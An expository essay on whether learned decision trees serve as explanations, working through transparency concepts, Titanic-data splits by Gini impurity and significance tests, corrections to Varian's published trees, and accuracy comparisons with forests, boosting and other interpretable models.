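# Can a decision tree learned from data serve as an explanation?

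## Decision trees, black boxes and what counts as an explanation

A decision tree is a model that makes a prediction through a sequence of questions about a case, where each answer determines the next question. In machine learning, an algorithm chooses these questions from records of past cases. Decision trees are the field's standard example of a transparent model. They are usually contrasted with black boxes, such as neural networks, whose outputs people can observe but whose workings they cannot follow. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy is lost by using a readable tree and what a person learns from reading one.

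### A small tree

Suppose a clinic wants to predict which patients will miss an appointment. It has records of 100 past appointments, 30 of them missed, and an algorithm turns the records into this tree (the numbers are invented):

- Has the patient missed an appointment before?
  - No: predict that the patient attends (60 patients, 6 missed)
  - Yes: was the appointment booked more than two weeks ahead?
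    - No: predict that the patient attends (15 patients, 4 missed)
    - Yes: predict that the patient misses it (25 patients, 20 missed)

Each question in the tree is called a split, and each end point is called a leaf. The prediction at a leaf is the more common outcome among the past cases that reached it. A path is the sequence of answers that leads a case to its leaf. This tree predicts 85 of the 100 appointments correctly, whereas always predicting attendance would be correct for 70.

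The clinic's tree is a classification tree because it predicts a category. A regression tree predicts a number, such as the length of a hospital stay. In *Classification and regression trees*, the statistician Wei-Yin Loh describes how the algorithm for either kind divides the data into smaller and smaller groups and fits a simple prediction inside each.

Most algorithms do this by greedy learning. They start at the top, try every available question, keep the one that best separates the outcomes, and repeat the search inside each new group without looking ahead. In the example, the question about earlier absences comes first because it leaves one group in which 60% missed their appointment and another in which 10% did. If the booking question had come first, the rates would have been 42% and 16%. Tree learners calculate a score for how well a question separates the outcomes, which a later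 example using the Titanic passenger list will show. Greedy learning can miss a pair of questions that separate the outcomes well when combined if neither is much use alone.

The algorithm also has no natural stopping point. The tree is wrong about 15 of the past appointments, and with enough further questions about birthdays and surnames the algorithm could isolate all 15. The tree would then fit the hundred records perfectly but probably do worse on the next patient. To correct this, the algorithm prunes the tree, cutting back branches that do not improve prediction on new cases.

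An ensemble combines many trees. A random forest averages their predictions, while boosting adds trees in sequence so that each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. Ensembles usually predict better than a single tree, but they are much harder to read, because a reader who can follow one tree still cannot see at a glance what five hundred do together.

### Where learned trees came from

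*Brief history of classification and regression trees* (Loh, 2015) dates the first regression tree algorithm, Automatic Interaction Detection, to 1963. Its inventors, Morgan and Sonquist, wanted to find interaction effects in survey data, where the influence of one factor depends on another (*Problems in the Analysis of Survey Data, and a Proposal*, 1963). The clinic tree contains such an effect. Among patients who have missed an appointment before, an early booking goes with a rise in absences from 27% to 80%; suppose that it makes no difference among the others. An equation that adds up a separate effect for each factor will not capture this difference accurately unless the analyst includes the combination, whereas repeated splitting can find it without the analyst specifying it.

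In Loh's chronology, the next generation includes CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984, and two algorithms by Ross Quinlan, ID3 in 1986 and C4.5 in 1993. Breiman's random forest followed in 2001. Quinlan came to trees from artificial intelligence, and his *Induction of Decision Trees* (1986) presents them as a way to use examples to build knowledge-based systems, which are programs that apply stored expertise. Quinlan (1996) credits the older divide-and-conquer method to Hunt and his co-workers. Statisticians wanted to find out which groups in a survey differed, and AI researchers wanted knowledge in a form that a program could store, so both had reason to look inside the tree as well as to run it.

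### The loan algorithm and the "common view"

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 handbook chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, uses a hypothetical lawsuit to argue for decision trees as a safeguard. A bank uses a learning algorithm to recommend mortgage applications for approval, and a rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because the algorithm never receives the applicant's race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling steadily. When the bank's critics submit ten genuine applicants whom human judges consider equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones.

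The two philosophers argue that if the algorithm is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why this happens, or even how. A decision tree or a Bayesian network (a diagram of variables with probabilities on the links between them) is much easier for a programmer to inspect, so an auditor might discover that the algorithm uses the addresses of applicants who were born or once lived in mostly poor areas.

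This is a thought experiment that cites a textbook for its claim about trees, and it shows what people expected of trees rather than what auditors find. The tree would show a split on address, but the auditor would have to already know, or learn from other data, that address stands in for race in that city.

Luke Muehlhauser quoted the passage in 2013, before the chapter appeared, in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the safety of advanced AI and employs Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser was setting out what he called a common view before raising difficulties for it. On this view, testing a system from outside gives some confidence that it will behave as intended, and a system open to inspection allows further checks, but the most capable methods tend to be the least transparent. He took the contrast from Nusser's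 2009 work on safety-related applications. Nusser wrote that neural networks predict well but are hard to interpret, while rule systems, decision trees and linear models are easy to interpret but usually predict less well.

A doctor who inspects the clinic's tree can review every prediction it will ever make, because every possible patient belongs to one of its three leaves. Tests don't guarantee that every case gets checked. In the replies to the forum version of *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, one commenter gave the example of quicksort, a common method for sorting lists. It will look fast on a thousand random lists, but someone who reads the code can construct a rare list on which it is very slow.

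It is less certain that transparent models must be less accurate. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off, at least for tabular data with meaningful features. Settling this dispute requires measurements.

Muehlhauser himself questioned the other half of the view, that some types of model are transparent and others are not. A logical system of 200 rules might be easier to follow than a Bayesian network of 200 nodes, he suggested, but it is much less clear which is easier at 100,000 of each, particularly since a user can at least query the network about a given proposition. He also asked whether a system's type reliably predicts its transparency, given that an engineer can express the same probabilistic model as logic or as a network. Some apparent transparency may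 come from the user interface rather than the system behind it. The MIRI essay leaves these questions open. The worry about scale is hard to dismiss for trees, though, because the reasons for calling the clinic's tree transparent do not apply to a decision tree with 50,000 leaves.

### Secret, or too complex to follow

Rudin distinguishes two kinds of black box: functions too complicated for any human to comprehend, and functions that their owners keep proprietary. Some models are both. She thinks COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict rearrest, is probably only proprietary, because its documentation suggests that people could interpret the model if the company released it.

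Publishing a model solves the problem of secrecy but not that of complexity. Outsiders at least know the input variables and mathematical form of a complex public model and can study its parts, whereas they may not even be able to submit test cases to a simple secret one. Rudin adds that wanting to keep a model secret can lead its owner to make it more complex, because competitors could easily reverse-engineer a very simple one.

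A decision tree can be a black box because it is secret or because people can't understand it. If a bank keeps its three-leaf tree as a trade secret, applicants can't inspect it. Applicants are hardly better off when a bank publishes a forest of five hundred deep trees, because the model is too large for them to follow. Access makes a model inspectable in principle, but whether anyone understands it in practice also depends on its size, the meaning of its features and the reader. Researchers have therefore tested how well people understand trees.

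### Three kinds of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers routinely called models interpretable without defining the term, and he divided transparency into three properties.

A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from input to prediction in a reasonable time. What counts as reasonable is subjective, but limited human capacity rules out many models; Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once. A whole tree can grow much faster than any path through it. Twenty levels of yes-or-no questions can produce more than a million leaves (2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576), while each prediction still requires answering only twenty questions. Lipton therefore suggests two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single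 prediction.

Which version matters depends on who is asking. A refused borrower may need only her own path through the tree. Rudin similarly points out that a credit model that would take several pages to write out could still give each rejected applicant a reason of one or two conditions. But the auditor in the mortgage lawsuit has to know what happens on the other paths to find out whether the bank treats two groups differently.

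The second property, decomposability, requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive meaning. A split such as "diastolic blood pressure over 150" meets this requirement, but a split on "feature 17 above 0.43" does not, however small the tree. The last property, algorithmic transparency, concerns the learning procedure. For linear models, it can be proved that training will reach a unique solution, even on unseen data, while deep neural networks have no comparable guarantee. Greedy tree learning falls somewhere in between, because anyone can check each step by hand, but a slight change in the data may produce a different tree.

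It is better to assess simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency separately, as Lipton did. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) arranges them as nested levels, so that a simulatable model is automatically decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That seems too simple, because a clerk could run a three-leaf tree on "feature 17" and "feature 4" in seconds without knowing what either feature measured.

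He concluded that decision trees, linear models and rule systems are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Researchers who compare models have had to account for this in their experiments. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which still uses the same three properties, caps the depth of its standard decision trees to make them simulatable, because choosing a tree is not enough by itself.

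### Three things a tree might explain

Transparency is a property of the model, but an explanation also needs something to explain. A learned tree could explain its own output, the behaviour of another model, or events in the world. It can explain one of these well and another badly, so each case, from the Titanic to the chess endgames, needs checking against all three.

We can explain a decision tree's own output by giving the path that led to it. For example, the clinic's model predicted a missed appointment because the patient had missed one before and booked more than two weeks ahead. This explanation is guaranteed to be accurate because the tree computes its prediction by following that path. It may still be a poor explanation if the path is very long or includes a question whose answer makes no difference to the prediction.

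Suppose the clinic buys a neural network and trains a tree, called a surrogate, to imitate the network's predictions. Rudin observes that "explanation" in machine learning most often means a second model like this, and she objects to the word. A surrogate that matches the network on 90% of cases misdescribes it on the other 10%. If the surrogate matched on every case, the clinic could discard the network and keep the tree. Even then, the tree might not show how the network works, because two models can give the same outputs from different features. Rudin would rather call surrogates summaries of predictions. This seems right for claims about how the network works, though a summary may be enough for a manager who only wants to know roughly which patients the network flags.

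Events in the world are the hardest of the three. Tree learners look for associations, and Lipton warns that an unobserved cause may lie behind both of the associated things. He cites a model of death from pneumonia, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The association was real, because those patients received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who could wait for treatment would have withdrawn the care that kept their risk low. A tree with a split on asthma could show accurately how it reaches its predictions and fit the old records well, but a reader who concluded that asthma protects people from pneumonia would still be wrong.

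Lipton does allow a more modest use, where a readable model suggests hypotheses for scientists to test. At the clinic, patients may miss appointments they booked long ago because they forget them. Or the appointments booked furthest ahead may be mostly routine check-ups, which patients care less about. The tree would look the same in either case, but only forgetting would give the clinic a reason to shorten the gap between booking and appointment. To find out whether forgetting is the cause, the clinic would have to shorten the gap for some patients and compare them with the rest.

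## Building a tree from the Titanic passenger list

The clinic's tree used invented numbers. Teachers of statistics and machine learning often build a tree from real records of the people aboard the Titanic, which sank in April 1912, killing about 1,500 of the roughly 2,200 aboard. The records hold a few facts about each person, such as sex, age and class of travel, and the task is to predict who survived. The dataset is small enough to work out the first split by hand.

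### Which list?

The list exists in several conflicting versions. The best-known version that includes the crew comes from *The "Unusual Episode" Data Revisited* (Dawson, 1995), whose figures come from the British Board of Trade's 1912 inquiry. This version covers 2,201 people, of whom 1,490 died and 711 survived. It records each person's class (first, second, third or crew), sex, and whether they were an adult or a child, but no names or exact ages.

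Dawson came to these figures through a classroom exercise in which teachers handed out a table of deaths in an "unusual episode" and students had to work out what the episode was. One of his students brought in a 1912 book about the sinking that listed 2,340 people aboard and 1,635 dead, whereas the table had 1,323 and 819. Dawson found that the table left out the crew and was probably derived from a passenger list kept by the shipping line.

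The line's list used "Miss" for both girls and grown women, and it gave third-class passengers no titles, so a compiler had to guess their sex from a first name or an initial. Witnesses at the inquiry also tended to understate the number of crew in the lifeboats and overstate the number of women and children saved. Dawson warned in 1998 that even the official figures contain mistakes. For instance, they show no deaths among first-class children, but there was one.

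The other common version has 1,309 passengers and no crew. It gives ages in years and details such as the number of siblings or spouses each passenger had aboard. *Survival of Passengers on the Titanic*, carData's documentation for one copy, lists age as missing for 263 passengers. Analysts who need ages often drop those passengers, leaving 1,046.

The 263 passengers of unknown age are not a random sample. The documentation for another copy of the data, rpart.plot's *Titanic data with passenger names and other details removed*, includes a small tree that predicts which records have missing values, and notes that the main indicator is a third-class ticket. Of the 263, 73 survived (28%), compared with 427 of the 1,046 passengers with known ages (41%) and 500 of all 1,309 (38%). A tree trained only on passengers of known age therefore learns from a group that was better off and more likely to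 survive than the passengers as a whole.

In *The Unsinkable Titanic Data*, Symanzik, Friendly and Onder counted 17 Titanic datasets in packages for the statistics language R as of September 2019. They advise anyone who uses one to name the exact source. The data are still being corrected, and *Titanic_2025* (2025), from the teaching dataset archive DASL, now lists 2,208 people.

### The first split by hand

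Many tree learners score a split by Gini impurity, which is the chance that two people drawn at random from a group, with replacement, had different outcomes. If a share *p* of the group survived, the chance of drawing a survivor and then a victim is *p*(1 − *p*), and the chance of drawing them in the opposite order is the same. So:

Gini impurity = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

The impurity is 0 if everyone in the group had the same outcome and 0.5 if exactly half survived. Of the 2,201 people in Dawson's data, 711 survived, a share of 0.323, so the starting impurity is 2 × 0.323 × 0.677 = 0.437. The learner looks for the question that lowers this value most.

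| Group | Died | Survived | Share surviving | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,490 | 711 | 32% | 0.437 |
| Women and girls | 126 | 344 | 73% | 0.392 |
| Men and boys | 1,364 | 367 | 21% | 0.334 |
| First class | 122 | 203 | 62% | 0.469 |
| Second class | 167 | 118 | 41% | 0.485 |
| Third class | 528 | 178 | 25% | 0.377 |
| Crew | 673 | 212 | 24% | 0.364 |

A split produces more than one group, so the learner averages their impurities, weighting each group by its size. For sex:

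(470/2,201) × 0.3924 + (1,731/2,201) × 0.3341 = 0.347

Splitting into all four classes gives an impurity of 0.400. Most tree learners allow only two branches at each split, so they have to combine the four classes into two groups. The best grouping puts first and second class on one side and third class and crew on the other, for an impurity of 0.406. Dawson's table also allows a split between adults and children, which gives 0.433, barely below the starting value. Splitting by sex gives a much lower impurity than any of these.

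When a split makes two groups, the fall in impurity equals twice the product of the groups' shares of the people, multiplied by the square of the difference between their survival rates. The survival rates differ by 52 percentage points between the sexes and by 28 between the two class groups. The class split divides the people a bit more evenly, but the squared difference for sex is more than three times as large, which outweighs that advantage. Children survived at a rate 21 percentage points higher than adults, but only 109 of the 2,201 people were children, so separating them reduces the average impurity only a little.

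The learner then repeats the search among the women and among the men. Of the 196 women and girls in third class, 106 died, compared with 20 of the other 274. Splitting the women by whether they were in third class lowers their impurity from 0.392 to 0.286. Among men, the best question about class separates first class from everyone else and lowers the impurity only from 0.334 to 0.330. Class mattered much more to a woman's chances than to a man's, which is the kind of interaction effect that Morgan and Sonquist wanted to find in surveys. Symanzik and colleagues reprint a tree that other researchers grew from the same table. It follows this pattern, splitting everyone by sex, then the women by whether they were in third class and the men by whether they were adults.

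### A four-leaf tree from class and age

Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, used the Titanic to introduce trees to other economists. Varian (2013), in *Big Data*, a paper that the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published in 2014, begins with a tree that has only two features to work with, class and age:

- Was the passenger in third class?
  - Yes: predict death (501 passengers, 370 died)
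  - No: was the passenger under 16?
    - Yes: predict survival (36 passengers, 34 survived)
    - No: was the passenger in second class?
      - Yes: predict death (233 passengers, 145 died)
      - No: predict survival (276 passengers, 174 survived)

The leaf counts give the tree's error rate. The tree is wrong about 131 passengers in the third-class leaf, 2 of the children, 88 older passengers in second class and 102 in first. That makes 323 mistakes in 1,046 passengers, or 31%. Predicting death for everyone would make 427 mistakes, or 41%.

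Varian writes that the tree misclassifies about 30% of the observations "in the testing set", meaning cases held back while the algorithm builds the model. But the counts printed in the leaves add up to 1,046, which is every passenger with a known age, so nobody is left to test on. The 31% is almost certainly the error on the data used to build the tree. Varian may have run a separate test that gave a similar figure, but if so, the printed counts don't come from it. The mistake probably makes little difference here, because a tree with four leaves has few chances to fit individual passengers, but it would be serious for a tree with a hundred leaves.

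The same tree also shows why learners use Gini impurity instead of simply counting mistakes. Before the split on being under 16, the best prediction for the 545 passengers in first and second class is survival, since 296 of them survived. After the split, survival is still the best prediction for both groups, since 34 of the 36 children and 262 of the 509 older passengers survived. The split corrects no mistakes on its own, so a learner that counted only mistakes would score it as no improvement. But the impurity falls from 0.496 to 0.473, because the split separates out a small group in which almost everyone survived. The next question, about second class, then corrects 57 mistakes among the older passengers.

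The usual way to prune a grown tree is to add a fixed penalty for each leaf to the number of mistakes and keep the version with the lowest total. The versions of Varian's tree include a single leaf that predicts death for everyone (427 mistakes), a two-leaf tree that splits only on whether a passenger was in third class (380 mistakes), and the full tree with four leaves (323 mistakes). With a penalty of 10 mistakes per leaf, the totals are 437, 400 and 363, so the learner keeps the full tree. With a penalty of 40, the totals are 467, 460 and 483, so it cuts the tree back to two leaves.

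The analyst chooses the size of the penalty by cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, ten parts, grow a tree on nine of them with a given penalty, and count its mistakes on the tenth. They repeat this for each part and for a range of penalties, then keep the penalty with the fewest mistakes on the held-back cases. Varian notes that some researchers prune more than this penalty would.

### A seven-leaf tree built from significance tests

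His other tree for the Titanic has more to work with. It can use sex and the number of siblings or spouses aboard, as well as class and age:

- Women and girls
  - First or second class (236 passengers)
  - Third class (152 passengers)
- Men and boys
  - First class
    - Aged 54 or under (123 passengers)
    - Over 54 (28 passengers)
  - Second or third class
    - Aged 9 or under
      - Up to two siblings or spouses aboard (24 passengers)
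      - More than two (16 passengers)
    - Over 9 (467 passengers)

At each leaf Varian draws a bar for the share of passengers who survived, so a reader can see how mixed the group is.

This is a conditional inference tree, which Hothorn, Hornik and Zeileis introduced in 2006. The algorithm chooses splits with significance tests. For each feature, it calculates a p-value, which is the chance of seeing an association with survival at least as strong as the one in the data if the feature were unrelated to survival. It adjusts the p-values for the number of features tested, picks the feature with the smallest one, and then looks for the best place to divide that feature. It repeats this inside each new group and stops when no feature has a p-value below a set threshold, commonly 5%.

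Testing each feature as a whole, and choosing one before choosing where to divide it, removes a bias toward features with many possible dividing points. A learner that uses Gini impurity compares every possible question about every feature together. Sex allows only one question, while age allows dozens (under 5 or not, under 6 or not, and so on), so age has more chances to look useful by luck.

A Gini learner usually grows a tree that is too large and then prunes it. A conditional inference tree instead stops growing on its own, and Varian says such trees tend to need very little pruning.

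With a few thousand people, a split can be statistically significant but barely improve the predictions, as Dawson's table shows. For a split into two groups, the chi-squared statistic, a standard measure of association, equals the number of people multiplied by the fraction of the impurity that the split removes. The split by sex removes 21% of the impurity and scores 457, while the split between adults and children removes 1% and scores 21. Any score above about 11 has a p-value under 0.001, so both splits would comfortably pass a significance test. With a few million people, almost any split that isn't pure noise would pass.

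The smallest groups raise the opposite worry, since the leaf for young boys with more than two siblings aboard contains only 16 passengers. Analysts can set a minimum leaf size, and *Titanic example*, which uses the same kind of algorithm, sets it at 30. That minimum would have ruled out the leaves of 16, 24 and 28 passengers in Varian's tree, and readers would not have seen the split on siblings.

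### Age as a step and as a slope

Varian's strongest case for trees as a way to look at data uses a tree learned from age alone. Its single rule predicts survival for passengers under 8.5 years old. A regression on the same data gives only a small effect of age, −0.0019 per year, with a p-value of 0.07, just short of the usual standard for significance.

Both results describe the data correctly. When Varian plots survival by age group, the youngest passengers survive more often, the oldest less often, and the rate hardly changes in between. A regression that gives age one coefficient has to use the same slope from 5 to 10 as from 35 to 40, so averaging over the long flat stretch hides a sharp drop after early childhood. A split can put all the change at one age. Varian concedes that an analyst who already suspected the pattern could add age groups to the regression. The tree found the break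 at childhood without being given those groups, though a single split cannot also show the lower survival of the oldest passengers.

He calls the regression logistic, but the coefficients belong to a linear one. A linear regression fits a straight line to outcomes coded as 0 or 1, whereas a logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve that keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. A fitted straight line always passes through the averages of the data, which makes the label easy to check. The average age in the passenger file is 29.88, according to the summary in *Data Attributes Assessment*, and:

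0.4648 − 0.001894 × 29.88 = 0.408

That is exactly the share of the 1,046 passengers who survived. If the coefficients came from a logistic regression, the same sum would give a survival probability of 60% at the average age, far above the true rate. The output in Varian's 2013 draft also has a column headed "t value". R uses that heading for linear models and "z value" for logistic ones.

The error doesn't undermine his point, since a logistic curve with a single coefficient for age also has to either rise or fall across all ages, but it does change how to read the numbers. The line starts at a 46% chance of survival for a newborn and falls to 31% at age 80. It never reaches 50%, so anyone who used it to predict who survived would predict that every passenger died, including the small children.

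### Different trees from the same passengers

The leaves of the seven-leaf tree also add up to 1,046, so both of Varian's larger trees describe the same people. They still disagree about many of them. If each leaf predicts its more common outcome, the results for six imaginary passengers are:

| Passenger | Four-leaf tree | Seven-leaf tree |
|---|---|---|
| Woman of 30, first class | Survives | Survives |
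| Woman of 30, second class | Dies | Survives |
| Woman of 30, third class | Dies | Dies |
| Man of 30, first class | Survives | Dies |
| Boy of 12, second class | Survives | Dies |
| Man of 30, third class | Dies | Dies |

The four-leaf tree starts with class because Varian left sex out of the variables it could split on. Most of the disagreement in the table comes from that choice. One tree uses Gini impurity and the other uses significance tests, but this doesn't explain the different first splits, because the Gini calculation on Dawson's table also puts sex first, by a wide margin.

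Both trees could use the 12-year-old boy's age, but they divide children from adults at different points. The four-leaf tree splits at 16, among first- and second-class passengers of both sexes. The seven-leaf tree splits at 9, among men and boys in second and third class, and the tree that uses age alone splits at 8.5 for everyone. Each split is the one that best separated the outcomes in one group, and the group depends on the questions that came before it. So none of these is a general age at which a passenger stopped counting as a child.

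Varian sums up the seven-leaf tree as "women and children first . . . particularly if they were traveling first class". The summary fits the women well but the children less well, because the tree doesn't split girls by age and it groups boys aged 10 and over in second and third class with the grown men.

A reader would learn even less from the four-leaf tree. Its leaf for older second-class passengers shows 145 deaths among 233 people, so they all seem to have faced somewhat poor odds. But in Dawson's table, which counts second-class passengers of all ages, 12% of the women and girls died, compared with 86% of the men and boys.

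## How much accuracy a single tree gives up

The smallest useful Titanic tree has a single split, on sex, and predicts that women and girls survived and men and boys died. In Dawson's data on 2,201 people, it is wrong about the 126 women and girls who died and the 367 men and boys who survived. With these 493 mistakes, its accuracy is 77.6%, compared with 67.7% for predicting that everyone died.

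A slightly larger tree does a little better. If it predicts death for women and girls in third class, the mistakes fall to 477. If it also separates boys from men and predicts survival for the boys in first and second class, the mistakes fall to 461. The resulting tree has five leaves and is 79.1% accurate.

No random forest or neural network could be more accurate than the five-leaf tree on this table. The few facts in Dawson's data divide the 2,201 people into just 14 kinds, and a model that works from these facts has to predict the same outcome for everyone of the same kind. Of the 862 men in the crew, for instance, 670 died and 192 survived, so every model is wrong about at least 192 of them. Adding up the smaller number for all 14 kinds gives a minimum of 461 errors, which is how many the five-leaf tree makes.

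The passenger list, with its ages and family details, leaves more room for improvement, but many of the scores people quote for it are hard to trust. Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, gives entrants the outcomes for 891 passengers and asks them to predict the other 418. Its public leaderboard includes perfect scores, which an entrant can get by looking up the answers, since the names and fates of all 1,309 passengers are public.

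Language models raise the same problem, because the web text they learn from probably includes copies of the Titanic file. A model that correctly predicts whether a passenger survived may have memorized the answer. Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026) warn of a similar problem in *Lost in Aggregation*, where some of the strong results of a model called TabSTAR may come from training on part of the benchmark used to test it.

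A fair comparison needs cases that were not used in training. *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution* (Efron, 2020) compares a tree with a forest on data from 812 very sick babies at an African facility, of whom 207 died. Staff had recorded 11 facts about each baby on entry, such as gestational age and body weight. In cross-validation, a tree with eight leaves had an error rate of 18% and a forest of 501 trees had 17%, a difference of about eight babies. A doctor could follow the tree without a computer, so many hospitals might reasonably prefer it.

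Efron's other example is much harder for a single tree. The data record the activity of 6,033 genes in each of 102 men, about half of whom have prostate cancer. He randomly split the men into two groups of 51 and trained a forest on one group, and it misclassified only one man in the other. When he repeated this with many random splits, the most common result was two mistakes. A boosted ensemble of 400 one-question trees also made two mistakes, although any one of those trees would have done barely better than guessing. A single tree grown on 51 men would run out of men to divide after a few questions, so it could use only a few of the genes.

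### Why trees are bad at adding things up

A tree gives the same prediction to every case in a leaf, so it can approximate a slope only with steps. Suppose an outcome rises steadily from 0 to 1 as one feature increases, with cases spread evenly across that range. A tree with four equal leaves would predict 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, leaving one sixteenth of the variation in the outcome unexplained. In general, *k* equal steps leave 1/*k*² unexplained, so ten leaves capture 99% of the variation along a single slope like this one.

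A tree needs many more leaves when several features each add something to the outcome. Suppose the outcome is the sum of five unrelated features like the one above. To give each feature four steps, the tree has to split each one again inside every group created by the others, which takes 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 leaves. With only 1,000 cases to learn from, some leaves would be empty. A linear regression could describe the same relation exactly with five slopes and a constant.

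Boosting avoids the problem because it adds trees together. Three one-question trees give one feature its four steps, so 15 are enough for all five features. Their sum makes exactly the same predictions as the tree with 1,024 leaves.

These 15 small trees are also fairly easy to read. A person can draw a staircase-shaped graph for each of the five features, find the case's height on each graph and add up the five heights. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) uses the same idea, learning a separate curve for each feature, and sometimes a few for pairs of features, then adding them up. An EBM has no single path from question to prediction, but it isn't a black box. So a model can be more accurate than a single tree and still be readable.

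Trees do best on the opposite kind of data, where a few features interact strongly, as sex and class do in the Titanic table.

### What averaging gains, and what it removes

Trees also lose accuracy because their structure depends heavily on which cases are in the sample. At each step a greedy learner picks the best question, even if another is almost as good. Among the men and boys on the Titanic, separating children from adults lowers the Gini impurity to 0.3297, and separating first class from everyone else lowers it to 0.3301. If three more boys had died in third class, the order would have reversed. The learner would then have split on first class, and every question below that split could have changed too.

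This instability is a problem for using the tree as an explanation, as the Boston mortgage data will show. It also makes the tree less accurate, because its prediction for a given person depends partly on chance.

Averaging many trees reduces the luck. Suppose there are *B* trees, each trained on a somewhat different sample, and each predicts the chance that a particular patient will miss an appointment. Let σ² be the variance of one tree's prediction, meaning how much it would vary from sample to sample, and let ρ be the correlation between the predictions of any two trees. The variance of the sum of the predictions contains *B* variances of σ² and *B*(*B* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the sum by *B* to get the average divides its variance by *B*², so:

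Variance of the average = [*B*σ² + *B*(*B* − 1)ρσ²] / *B*² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*B*

The second term shrinks as the number of trees grows, but the first term stays the same. Suppose that a single tree's prediction typically varies by 10 percentage points (σ = 10). The average then varies by:

| Number of trees | If ρ = 0.6 | If ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 10 | 8.0 points | 6.1 points |
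| 100 | 7.8 points | 5.5 points |
| 500 | 7.8 points | 5.5 points |

Going from 100 trees to 500 hardly helps, and Efron's forest for the babies changed little after 200 trees. Making the trees less alike helps much more. A random forest does this by growing each tree on a random sample of the records, drawn with replacement, and by letting each split choose from only a random subset of the features. The subset usually has as many features as the square root of the total, or about three of the babies' 11. This probably makes each tree a little worse, but its mistakes have less in common with those of the other trees.

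Averaging can't correct a mistake that all the trees tend to make. If every tree is too small to follow a slope, their average will be off in the same way. Forests therefore use large trees, which can follow the data closely but vary a lot from sample to sample, and rely on averaging to remove much of the variation. A tree meant for people to read has to be small, so it can't take advantage of this.

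When many trees are averaged, a prediction no longer follows a single path. The clinic's small tree can explain a patient's prediction with two answers at most. In a forest of 500 trees, she follows 500 paths, and if each path has ten questions, her prediction depends on 5,000 answers. Perhaps 310 trees predict that she will miss the appointment and 190 predict that she will attend. A different answer about her booking might switch 40 of the trees without changing the result, so we can't say that this answer decided it, and the same may be true of every other answer.

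A programmer could in principle merge the whole forest into one tree that makes identical predictions, as with the 15 small trees above, but that tree would usually be far too large to read.

### Breiman's two cultures

Leo Breiman worked first on single decision trees, with CART, and then on random forests. His *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) describes most statisticians as assuming a model of how the data arose and then estimating its parameters. A much smaller group, which included Breiman, treats the process as unknown and looks for the function that predicts best. He graded single trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction.

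He argued that a model that predicts poorly may also be a poor guide to whatever produced the data, so he didn't conclude that people who want to understand something should use trees. He thought analysts could learn more from an accurate forest, using tools that measure how much each feature contributes, than from a simple model that fits badly. If he was right, the model whose output is easiest to explain may not be the best one for learning about the world.

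In a reply published alongside the paper, the statistician David Cox pointed out that scientists often want predictions for conditions quite different from those in their data. One of his examples was how cancer rates would change if doctors cut the medical use of X-rays by 10%. A model that does well on held-back records from the same source may not help with this, whether it is a forest or a readable tree, because those records were collected without the cut. Cox thought that such predictions need some understanding of the underlying process.

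Efron returned to the dispute in 2020 and distinguished three tasks. Prediction means getting new cases right, estimation means learning the underlying relation that noise obscures, and attribution means identifying which features matter. Efron says that forests, boosting and neural networks focus on prediction and neglect the other two. He considers these methods a powerful addition to statistics, but says they still need substantial development before scientists can use them routinely.

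His two examples suggest that this matters most when predictions depend on many weak signals. For the babies, the features in the tree's splits agreed well with those that were significant in a conventional regression, so the tree was reasonable for attribution as well as prediction. In the prostate data, the ensemble predicted well by combining a great many weak signals, so a short list of important genes would leave out most of what made it work.

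Breiman's grades describe a general tendency, which Rudin disputes. Newer comparisons show more clearly how much accuracy a single tree loses and how much that loss varies.

### Trees against other readable models

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, 137 with a numerical outcome and 79 with a yes-or-no outcome. Its greedy trees can be at most six questions deep, so they have at most 64 leaves.

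For numerical outcomes, trees ranked in the bottom group along with the linear models. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, scored best. Trees did better than linear models on curved relations but did poorly when the relation was close to a straight line, as we would expect from the arithmetic about steps.

Trees also ranked lower when the test cases had outcomes in a range missing from the training data. A regression tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in a leaf, so it can never predict a value higher than the highest in its training data. A tree trained only on houses that cost less than $500,000 can't predict a price of $2 million for a mansion. A forest averages the predictions of many such trees, so it has the same limit.

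For yes-or-no outcomes, the choice of method mattered much less. EBMs were slightly ahead and Naive Bayes, a simple method, was clearly behind, but the study found no reliable order among the rest, including trees and logistic regression. Someone who has already decided on a readable classifier therefore gives up little accuracy, on average, by choosing a tree. The study didn't include any black boxes, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a tree gives up compared with them.

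### Trees against boosted ensembles

*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compares trees with black boxes on seven public datasets. Its ensembles are a random forest and XGBoost, a widely used boosting program. The comparison uses the macro F1 score, which has a maximum of 1. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and the macro version gives every outcome category equal weight.

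| Dataset | Single tree | Random forest | XGBoost | Tree's gap to XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers leaving | 0.735 | 0.747 | 0.750 | 0.015 |
| Adult incomes | 0.787 | 0.799 | 0.815 | 0.028 |
| Spam | 0.915 | 0.947 | 0.957 | 0.042 |
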